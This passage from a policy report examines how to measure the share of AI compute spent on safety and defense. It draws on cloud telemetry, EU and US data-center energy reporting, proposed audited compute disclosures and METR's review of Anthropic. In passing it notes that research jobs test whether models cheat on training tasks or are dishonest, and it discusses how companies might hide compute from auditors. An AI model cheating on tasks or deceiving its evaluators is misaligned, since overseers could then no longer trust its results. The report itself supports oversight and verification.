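| Security firm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Bank | 400,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Both | 500,000 | 100,000 (20%) | 110,000 (22%) |

The estimate is only two percentage points too low because the provider's two errors happen to mostly cancel. It wrongly included 30,000 GPU-hours and missed 40,000. If the bank doubled its search for intruders and cut other work by the same amount, the true share would rise to 30 percent, but the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

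Security firms probably use a much smaller part of a real cloud. If they used 2 percent of it, the provider would report a defense share of 2 percent no matter what its other customers did. The next table gives the true share under different assumptions.

| Share of other customers' use that is defense | True share, if half of security firms' use is defense | True share, if 90% of it is |
|---|---|---|
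| 0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 11.6% |

The estimate changes by less than a percentage point depending on how security firms use their chips, but it can change several-fold depending on how banks, hospitals and shops use theirs. To improve the estimate, a provider should ask a random sample of its ordinary customers how they use their chips before refining its list of security firms.

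Knowing who the customer is helps even less when the customer is an AI company. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, and its safety experiments, its safeguard classifiers and a teenager's request for homework help could all appear on the same bill.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to help governments oversee the largest AI projects, much as banks help to detect money laundering. A provider would verify the identity of any customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model, ask what the chips were for, and check the answer against telemetry. It could cut off customers who broke the rules. The proposal was not meant to measure safety work.

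Heim and colleagues also suggested giving governments anonymous, aggregated statistics on compute use, which are closer to what measuring the safety and defense share requires. Each quarter, a provider might report its total GPU-hours, how many went to inference, and how many of those inference hours customers had tagged as safety or defense. To limit the reporting burden, their plan covers only the largest workloads. It would have to cover more customers, because much of the world's cyber defense may consist of small workloads.

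No US law now requires reports like these. The proposal built on an October 2023 executive order, which the government rescinded in January 2025. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of certain AI models. In its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the AI policy archive AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

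A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gives data centers a reason to examine their customers, but for a different purpose. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the new rule brings controls on remote access into line with controls on shipping the chips.

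According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and data centers that share work over a network count as one. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

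To comply, a data center must know where its customers and their parent companies have their headquarters, and how much computing power they get. It does not have to know what they use that power for, so the rule should improve records of identity and quantity but not of purpose. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports would be of little use for measuring how much compute goes to protection.

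Customers could reasonably object to detailed records even if the records left out all content. The MIT results suggest that a minute of fairly crude telemetry can reveal the design of a neural network. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's parameters, which can be a company's most valuable secret. A provider that stored such signals to classify its customers' work would be holding data that attackers would want to steal. Quarterly totals carry much less risk and are enough to calculate a share.

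Government surveillance is harder to guard against. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and to 2022 US orders requiring Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A French hospital might not want an American company to tell the US government how little computing power the hospital uses to defend its network. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, under agreements between allies.

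Companies that own their chips have no independent provider to do the reporting. Google, for example, develops AI models and runs the data centers they use. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider with such close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by a regulator, who could examine the company's workload logs.

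### Work that the hardware hides

Confidential computing will probably reduce what providers can see. It uses hardware to keep a customer's code and data in a protected area that the provider's staff and software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data center processors from AMD and Intel. A provider would still know who the customer was, how many chips they rented and how much electricity the machines drew. But it might lose the more detailed readings from inside the chip, and it could not inspect a disputed job to see what was running.

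The same hardware can restore some visibility by issuing signed reports on the software it runs. When a job starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if the software changes. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can check that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compare the fingerprint with that of a program they have already examined.

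*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes on-chip meters that would count clock cycles or other signs of activity. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator can forge ordinary telemetry or replay it from an earlier job. Signing the meter readings would help with this.

An auditor could use a fingerprint and a meter reading together to tell the online shop's two jobs apart. The assistant and the checker would have different fingerprints if the fingerprint covered the model's instructions as well as the model. The auditor could examine the checker once, add its fingerprint to a list of protective programs, and from then on count its GPU-hours without seeing any conversations.

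A company could still inflate its share by running the approved checker on meaningless text, and the auditor would have to examine the checker again whenever the company changed the checker's instructions. Heim and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these uses of confidential computing in working data centers. Even if someone does, fingerprints will work better for a classifier that runs unchanged for months than for safety research, where researchers may rewrite the program for every experiment.

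## What electricity figures can show

Confidential computing can hide what a chip is running, but a data center's electricity use can still be metered, and governments have begun to collect the readings. The European Commission, citing the International Energy Agency, says the world's data centers use about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use. That total covers email, film streaming and bank records as well as AI.

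### The EU's reporting scheme

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centers to report their energy use every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Operators must report for any site whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. If each AI chip and its share of the server draw 1.4 kilowatts, about 360 chips reach that threshold, so most sites running AI models on a commercial scale should be above it.

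Operators report the site's total energy use and the energy that reaches the computing equipment. They also report water use, reused heat, renewable energy, floor area and storage capacity. They can base server capacity on several sources, including results from a standard test and a table of part numbers for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The CPU table is a poor guide to AI capacity, since AI models run mainly on other chips. There is no field for whether a site runs AI, whether it does training or inference, or what the work is for.

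The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Officials in Brussels and in a data centre's own country can see that centre's figures but must keep them confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the confidentiality rule to early 2024, when Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article to the law. The Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the rule could violate EU transparency rules. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to drop the rule.

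The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. People close to the matter said the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public, though most sites had never reported.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts 770 sites that reported in the first round, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199. Germany supplied 335 of them. Ireland, a major center for the industry, supplied 18 of an estimated 123, and six countries supplied no usable data. The true response rate could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 sites are large enough to have to report, and only 608 of the 770 were known to be above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold.

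Some of the gaps come from colocation centers, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. These centers made up more than half of the sites that reported, and their operators may not have the customers' performance data. In the first round, data center operators could also leave out total energy use if they had technical difficulty measuring it.

The figures that operators did submit contain errors. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which would use about 150 gigawatt-hours (million kilowatt-hours) if it ran at full power all year. The average reported use was 15.5 gigawatt-hours, about a tenth of that. The medians, 1,287 kilowatts and 5.4 gigawatt-hours, are much more plausible and imply use at nearly half of full power. A few operators probably entered their capacity in the wrong unit. Schmidt and Joyner report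 that the Commission considers only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable.

Coverage looks worse when measured by energy. If each of the 770 sites used the reported average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours, together they would use about 15 terawatt-hours. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's figure for all EU data centers in 2024 as 68 terawatt-hours. The figures are for different years, but the gap is too large for growth to explain.

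In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme that would give each data centre a public label. The proposal is subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the member states, and the first labels should appear in 2027. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) adds that the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027.

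The labels would give more detail about efficiency than about size. Under the March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a label would show the site's name, operator and location, its grades for energy and water efficiency, and its size band, but not its energy use. The top band starts at 10 megawatts, so it would include both a single large hall and a campus a hundred times its size. The accompanying draft regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would amend the confidentiality rule to allow the labels. It would also end the collection of figures on data traffic, which some operators had found hard to report. Neither draft adds a question about AI.

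### Official figures in the United States

The United States does not yet collect comparable national data. Its official figures come largely from models such as the one Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) use in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They start from shipments of computing equipment, estimate how much electricity each device uses in a year, and then add cooling. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

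On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses and a total cost to respondents of $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per site. This is very cheap compared with the other methods for measuring AI use. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures.

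The notice does not list the questions or specify whether answering would be mandatory. Voluntary pilots that began in March in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC included questions about servers as well as electricity and cooling, so the national form might too. A question about the number of AI chips would help more than another about cooling, and the public can suggest one until January 26, 2027.

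Other US rules would collect data through electricity companies. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to include computing sites in one of its regular electricity forms. It also reports that federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers drawing 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. Fifty megawatts can power about 30,000 AI chips, allowing 20 percent extra for cooling and other overhead.

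### From the meter to the purpose

To work out how much of a site's electricity goes to protective inference, an analyst has to subtract cooling and other overhead, then non-AI computing, then training. The rest goes to AI inference, and the analyst must then split it by purpose.

The EU scheme measures the first of these steps. One meter records all the electricity entering the site, and others record how much passes through the battery-backed supplies that keep the computers running during a power cut. Dividing the site's total by the amount passing through these supplies gives its power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 20 percent more electricity than its computing equipment does.

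Outsiders have to approximate even this step, because the Commission publishes total energy and an average PUE but no total for computing equipment. It weights the average by each site's total energy, so dividing total energy by the average PUE slightly underestimates how much computing equipment uses. If two sites each use 100 gigawatt-hours, one with a PUE of 1.2 and the other with a PUE of 2.0, their computing equipment uses 83 and 50 gigawatt-hours, or 133 in all. Their average PUE is 1.6, and dividing 200 by 1.6 gives 125.

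Meters don't measure the steps after that, so the analyst has to make assumptions. The table starts with 100 gigawatt-hours at a site with a PUE of 1.2 and applies invented low and high values to each unmeasured step.

| What remains | Basis | Low, GWh | High, GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All site electricity | Metered | 100 | 100 |
| Computing equipment | Metered | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| AI computing | Assumed, 40–60% | 33.3 | 50.0 |
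| AI inference | Assumed, 50–70% | 16.7 | 35.0 |
| Protective inference | Assumed, 1–6% | 0.17 | 2.1 |

The high result is more than twelve times the low one. Even with exact figures for the site's AI computing and its training, the high result would still be six times the low one, entirely because of the uncertainty about purpose.

Operators could measure details that an annual electricity total leaves out. If they keep their AI servers in separate rows, they can meter those rows separately, and rapid power readings from individual chips can distinguish training from inference, as the telemetry experiments showed. Meters alone could not separate safety and defense work from other inference, because both draw power in the same way.

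A data center hall with 10,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each draws 14 megawatts, or 16.8 megawatts with 20 percent added for overhead. If 5 percent of the work is for safety, it accounts for only 0.84 megawatts of the metered total.

Ordinary changes can be that large. Hot weather that raised the overhead from 20 to 26 percent of the chips' draw would add 0.84 megawatts, as would a 5 percent rise in the chips' power use from higher customer demand. Averaging over a year smooths out such swings, and the separate meter for computing equipment removes the effect of the weather, but neither shows what the chips are used for. If the company ended all its safety work and gave those 500 chips to a team building a shopping assistant, the load could stay at exactly 16.8 megawatts.

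### Energy per prompt

Another approach is to measure the energy used by individual tasks and multiply by the number of tasks. Google's August 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 of that, and the processors and memory supporting them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and the data center's overhead added about 0.02 each. The estimate excludes training, the user's device and the internet connection to the data center.

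Google's energy measurement would include any safety screening that ran on the measured machines. But Google divided the energy by type of equipment, not by model, so readers cannot separate the energy used for screening from the energy used to generate the answer. Anyone who added a separate estimate for screening might count that energy twice.

Sam Altman had put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours two months earlier, without explaining what he included. The gap between that figure and Google's 0.24 is therefore weak evidence of which company's system was more efficient, especially as Google's figure is a median and Altman's is an average. Both figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that its median had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. And both describe short chatbot exchanges, whereas agents that may run for hours now do much of the protective work.

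If companies published the energy and number of each kind of task, the safety and defense share would follow from simple arithmetic:

share = (energy of all protective tasks) / (energy of all tasks).

The next table does this for one day at an imaginary company, using the mean energy of each kind of task.

| Task | Number per day | Energy each, Wh | Total, MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | 1 billion | 0.3 | 300 |
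| Safety checks on those replies | 1 billion | 0.003 | 3 |
| Agents searching software for flaws | 100,000 | 150 | 15 |

Protective work uses 18 of the 318 megawatt-hours, or 5.7 percent. The agents use most of that electricity, even though there are 10,000 safety checks for every search. If a search used 300 watt-hours on average, the share would be 9.9 percent. A company that measured its chatbot's electricity use carefully but guessed at its agents' could therefore get the share badly wrong.

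The missing task counts are a bigger obstacle than the missing energy figures. An outsider can run an open-weight model on a metered machine to estimate roughly how much energy a security scan uses, but only the companies know how many scans there were. Anthropic has published a count of the agent decisions it analyzed, but not the energy used to check them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use, but this can be done without counting tasks by purpose.

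### What energy reports give away

Annual site totals reveal almost nothing about individuals. The hall above would use 147 gigawatt-hours in a year, a total that covers millions of conversations but doesn't include what anyone wrote. This is an advantage over sorting customers' prompts, which requires elaborate privacy protection even when nobody reads them.

Companies have more to lose from disclosing electricity figures. A rival could divide a site's computing energy by the power of one chip to get a rough ceiling on how many chips were running, and could follow the company's expansion from year to year. Much of this is hard to hide anyway, since large data centers are visible from the road and often listed in commercial directories. Hourly readings would be more sensitive than yearly totals because they might show when a large training run started.

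Security is the better reason to keep some electricity figures secret. A list that ranked sites by electricity use would help an attacker choose which one to cut off, particularly if it also described their backup power, which EU operators have to report. A company's total for a whole country would not single out a building unless the company had only one there.

The EU regulation allows averages by size or type of site only when the group has at least three sites, but it sets no such minimum for national totals. Malta, Latvia, Croatia and Hungary each had one site in the first round. If the Commission published those countries' totals as the regulation provides, it would reveal the energy use of single sites, which it must keep confidential.

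### Checking a company's total

Electricity figures are most useful for checking the denominator of the safety and defense share, which is total inference. A company can inflate its share by overstating its safety work or by leaving out some of its other inference, and only the omission might be detectable from metered electricity use.

Suppose the company that runs the hall used 4.4 million GPU-hours for safety last year. Its 10,000 chips supplied 87.6 million GPU-hours, so the true share is 5 percent. The company reports a total of only 43.8 million, which lets it claim 10 percent. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the reported hours would use about 61 gigawatt-hours, but the meter for computing equipment shows about 123. Idle chips could account for some of the difference, but they draw much less power than busy ones, so an auditor would have good reason to ask what else was running.

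The same comparison can expose undeclared chips. If the company declared 10,000 chips and the equipment used 200 gigawatt-hours, the 77 gigawatt-hours beyond what those chips would need could run about 6,300 more for a year. The extra electricity might have powered ordinary servers, so the reading would justify an inspection rather than an accusation. A few hundred hidden chips would use too little electricity to distinguish from ordinary variation.

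A regulator that relies on a register compiled by utilities could miss a site that generates its own power. The EU scheme counts that power. A developer could also stay out of a register with a 50-megawatt minimum by splitting 60,000 chips among three sites of about 34 megawatts each.

Electricity use is harder to measure in rented space, because an AI company may share a meter with other tenants. The regulator would then need a reading for each tenant. The EU's rules let colocation operators collect their customers' figures anonymously, and an operator who did so could report an accurate total for the building without knowing how much of it the AI company used.

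## The proposal for audited compute disclosures

Electricity readings can reveal that a company's compute total is wrong, but only the company's own records show how much of that total went to safety work. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, uses those records. Each AI company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The project calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

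In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must establish that the company divides the compute the auditor can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute hidden elsewhere. Lifland would like companies to publish the results, but considers publication less necessary than audited records.

### From job log to public report

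The company would log every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. Entries for research jobs would also include the owner, the code and the datasets. Entries for inference would also include the account, the model, the number of tokens and, unless the company has agreed not to keep it, the text. The company would also mark customers' jobs whose results fed into training.

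Links between entries help trace jobs that agents start themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods and the agent launches 40 experiments, the links connect each experiment to the researcher's request.

This table simplifies the sample log that Dean and Larsen made up.

| Kind of job | Chip | GPU-hours | Model | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | GB200 | 96,000 | – | Training program, web text |
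| Customer inference | TPU v7 | 310 | m5 | 41 million tokens |
| Customer inference | Trainium2 | 0.4 | m5-mini | 52,000 tokens |
| Internal inference | H100 | 45 | m6-preview | 6.2 million tokens |
| Monitoring | H100 | 8 | misuse-clf-3 | 41 million tokens |
| R&D | GB200 | 12,400 | – | Testing program, reinforcement learning tasks |

The company then converts the four types of chip into one unit, and the conversion rate alone can change the safety share. Suppose a company has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, and its safety researchers use 8,000 of the H100s. If a newer chip counts as two H100s, safety gets 5.3 percent of the compute. If it counts as three, safety gets 4 percent.

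Next, AI models and people sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The last job in the table might test whether a model cheats on the tasks or whether the tasks are hard enough to train the next model on, so someone has to read the code or ask its owner.

After estimating how much of its compute sat idle, the company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include the method, the chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects.

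Each job has to be logged because the same chips can be used for different purposes. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. An auditor who counted the chips in each building would learn little if the same chips served customers in the afternoon and ran experiments at night.

### Several safety shares from one report

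Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an imaginary company. It uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, 2 percent for customer use that feeds back into training, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent, other R&D takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The copy on the project's blog includes the 2 percent in the 19, but the figures add up to 100 only if the two are separate.

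The second version is the milder limit described earlier. Capabilities R&D gets 19 percent, customers get 51 percent, and classifiers and other R&D get 11 percent each. About 1 percent feeds back into training, and 7 percent is still idle. The table lists several possible safety shares for both versions.

| Safety share | Original division | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, out of all compute | 4% | 11% |
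| Classifiers, out of customer-facing compute | 16% | 17% |
| Other R&D, out of all R&D | 6% | 37% |
| Classifiers and other R&D, out of all compute | 8% | 22% |
| Classifiers and other R&D, out of busy compute | 9% | 24% |

Customer-facing compute here means all compute used to serve customers, including the classifiers. The classifiers' share of customer-facing compute hardly changes, but their share of all compute nearly triples. The company screens each conversation about as heavily as before but has more conversations to screen.

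The 6 percent for other R&D is close to the figure Anthropic reported for safety research in July, but the two are not comparable. Other R&D includes any research that does little for capabilities, which might include redesigning the buttons in a phone app. If half of other R&D in the original division were product work, safety research would take 2 percent of the company's compute and the combined protective share would fall from 8 to 6 percent.

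None of these figures is a share of inference, because the R&D lines combine training with the inference that researchers use. The example also has no separate line for monitors that watch the company's own agents. But the database marks which jobs are inference and which are monitoring, so with little extra work a company could publish a second breakdown of inference alone.

### Defining capabilities activities

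Dean and Larsen's broad category of capabilities compute mainly covers experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

Westover and Sheffield offer a more detailed definition for the same purpose. It excludes "narrow safety activities", "narrow product development", and serving customers. They exclude customers' use because outside access spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

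Their preference for over-counting capabilities suits a cap. If a harmless project is wrongly counted, the company loses some of its allowance, but if a harmful one is missed, progress continues without the regulator's knowledge. They also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

These choices are sensible for limiting capabilities, but they cause problems for anyone measuring safety. An activity that uses half a percent of a company's compute is negligible next to capabilities R&D at 64 percent, but it is an eighth of the 4 percent that goes to other R&D. Deliberately over-counting capabilities R&D also lowers the safety figure, as Anthropic's strict treatment of mixed-purpose work did.

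A cap also gives nobody much reason to check the boundary between safety research and product work. Both fall outside the cap, so a company gains nothing by moving a project from one to the other, and an auditor can enforce the cap without checking the difference. If the definition proved hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exclusion for safety work, for product work or for both. Dropping the safety exclusion would make the cap easier to enforce, but safety research would then be counted as capabilities work, and readers could no longer tell the two apart.

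According to Gan, an earlier plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. A safety minimum requires measuring how much compute goes to safety, and it gives companies a reason to label product work, as well as capabilities research, as safety. An auditor would then have to police a boundary that doesn't matter under a cap.

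Some people would rather restrict which models may do AI research than how much compute it gets. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a compute cap with a rule that companies may use only models several months old for this research. They judge the cap about as good or slightly better, but think they may very well change their minds. Lifland argues that the model-age rule would also need audited disclosures, because a company could otherwise run its newest model on compute hidden from the auditor. The database lists the model and time of every inference job, which is most of what an auditor would need. But companies would only have to distinguish AI research from other work, not safety research from capabilities research, so their disclosures might not show what share of compute goes to safety.

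A report would measure safety better if it divided R&D into four lines: safety only, capabilities only, mixed, and product. A regulator could still enforce a cap by adding the mixed line to capabilities.

### Sampling the labels

To sample projects in proportion to their compute, an auditor can number every GPU-hour in the non-capabilities pool, pick 30 numbers at random and look up the projects they belong to. On each draw, a project that used 12,400 GPU-hours is 1,550 times as likely to come up as one that used 8. A company cannot lower the odds that some part of a big project is picked by splitting it into small ones, because the hours remain in the pool.

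If a fraction p of the pool has a false label, the chance that n draws all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

The next table applies this to a single report with 30 draws and to three months of fortnightly reports with 180 draws in total. It also covers an auditor who recognizes only half of the false labels they draw, which could realistically happen when the projects are hard to understand.

| Pool with a false label | 30 draws | 30 draws, auditor recognizes half | 180 draws |
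|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 86% | 16% |
| 2% | 55% | 74% | 3% |
| 5% | 21% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | 21% | under 0.1% |

An auditor who makes thirty draws will usually catch mislabeling of 10 percent of the pool, but will miss mislabeling of 2 percent more than half the time. With repeated draws, a company that kept 2 percent of the pool under a false label for three months would have only a 3 percent chance of escaping detection, if the auditor recognized every false label.

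These are percentages of the non-capabilities pool, which is small. If the pool is the other R&D in the original example, 10 percent of it is 0.4 percent of the company's compute. A regulator enforcing a cap could tolerate errors of that size. But the sample excludes the capabilities pool, so it would miss any safety research the company had classified as capabilities. An auditor measuring safety would have to sample both pools.

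They would also need many more draws, because measuring the size of a problem takes a larger sample than detecting it. If one of 30 draws had a false label, the mislabeled part could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 17 percent of the pool. To estimate a safety share of around 6 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor would need about 2,200 draws. Many draws would land in the same few large projects, so the auditor would read fewer than 2,200 projects.

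### How large an error is tolerable

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies under a cap would have strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. (This has nothing to do with Anthropic's 6 percent.)

They most likely mean six percentage points of a company's compute. That would be accurate enough to distinguish their two examples, where capabilities take 66 percent (60 to 72) and 20 percent (14 to 26) of compute, counting the customer use that feeds into training. It would be much less useful for measuring safety. A combined protective share of 8 percent could be from 2 to 14 percent if the whole error fell on that part of the report, and the 4 percent for other R&D could contain no safety research.

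If they mean 6 percent of each figure instead, the same 8 percent would be accurate to within half a point. A sample of thirty projects is too small for that precision, though a much larger audit might achieve it.

The error could also leave the safety share unaffected, for example if it were in the split between customers' use and capabilities research. If a report gave an error for each line, rather than one for the whole, readers could see where the uncertainty was.

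Dean and Larsen name several ways a report could still be wrong. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without their knowledge. A company could also drift into convenient answers without anyone lying, particularly about research it does on outside compute and capabilities work it labels as something else. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company does neither. They also want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punished, such as a financial filing, so that chief executives and boards have a reason to order their own checks.

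### Re-running jobs

An auditor can test a log entry by rerunning the job with the saved code, data and model on chips they trust, then comparing the results and chip time with the log. The auditor can't require an exact match, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers. But the allowed difference must be small enough that a smaller model wouldn't pass for the one in the log.

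An auditor can usually check a language model's answer in much less chip time than it would take to generate the answer again. A model normally generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An auditor who already has the finished answer can run all its tokens through the model together and see whether the model assigns them high probabilities.

Training runs are too big to repeat in full, but the auditor can repeat part of one. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training. The auditor starts from one copy, runs the training program to the point where the company saved the next, and compares the result with that saved copy.

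If each check takes 100 GPU-hours and the auditor does 30 every two weeks, the checks would use 3,000 GPU-hours. That is less than 0.01 percent of the 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks to a company with 100,000 chips. Re-running 1 percent of all the company's computation would take 336,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to giving the auditor 1,000 chips permanently.

Compute used for audits would count as verification, and therefore as protective work. If the company in the original example used idle chips to re-run 1 percent of its jobs, its protective share would rise from 8 to 9 percent without any change in its safety research. A report should therefore list audit compute separately.

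An auditor can re-run a job to check that the log describes the computation correctly, but this doesn't reveal the job's purpose. If researchers tested a model for dishonesty, the auditor would get the same scores again and still not know whether the company wanted them for a safety paper or to choose which version of the model to train further. To learn that, the auditor would have to look at how the company used the results.

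No one can re-run a job that is missing from the log. To detect missing jobs, the auditor needs an inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones, to compare with its purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. Even a complete inventory would not include some outside compute. Lifland notes that a company could use other companies' models for its own AI research. The chips would then belong to someone else, and the work would look like ordinary customer use.

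### Text that the company did not keep

Auditors also cannot read or re-run an inference job if the company has not kept the text. Dean and Larsen's database omits transcripts for customers with zero data retention, and transcripts from any monitor that reads those customers' text. It still contains the account, model, GPU-hours and number of tokens for these jobs.

An auditor can use the log's numbers alone to look for evidence that the company screened a whole job. In the sample log, the misuse classifier read 41 million tokens, exactly as many as in one of the customer jobs. If the classifier's entry points to that job, the match is good evidence that the company screened all of it. The match doesn't show whether the screening worked or what the customer was doing.

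If a third of customer use in the original example came with zero data retention, the auditor would have no text for 7 percent of the company's compute, nearly as much as the classifiers and other R&D use together. The missing text would also matter for a cap, because the auditor could not confirm that those jobs served customers.

A company might be able to label each request before deleting it, as described earlier for cyber defense. An auditor could test the labeling program by opening ordinary accounts under the same contract and sending requests with known purposes. If the program categorized 95 of 100 test requests correctly, its totals would deserve some trust, even though nobody could check the labels on real customers' requests. Without such a test, the report should list the compute used on text that wasn't kept separately.

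Dean and Larsen's database would also allow a company not to keep transcripts of some of its internal inference. Companies have fewer good reasons for this than their customers do, except in matters such as legal advice and personnel files. An auditor could reasonably ask a company to keep nearly all of its research agents' transcripts.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The closest thing so far to an outside audit of this kind is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and the training compute used in each domain, and it interviewed staff. An outside evaluator has therefore already seen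 compute records at a leading AI company, although METR was measuring the speed of research, not how much of it concerned safety.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. However, Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the reasoning.

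METR did better than simply blacking out text by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers uncertain. That makes the redactions more serious, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

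Outside access was still valuable, as an earlier Anthropic report shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A safety share could mislead in the same way. A company whose best estimate was 5.1 percent, with a range from 3 to 7, could truthfully announce that safety research took "more than 5 percent".

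METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written under the same redaction terms, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

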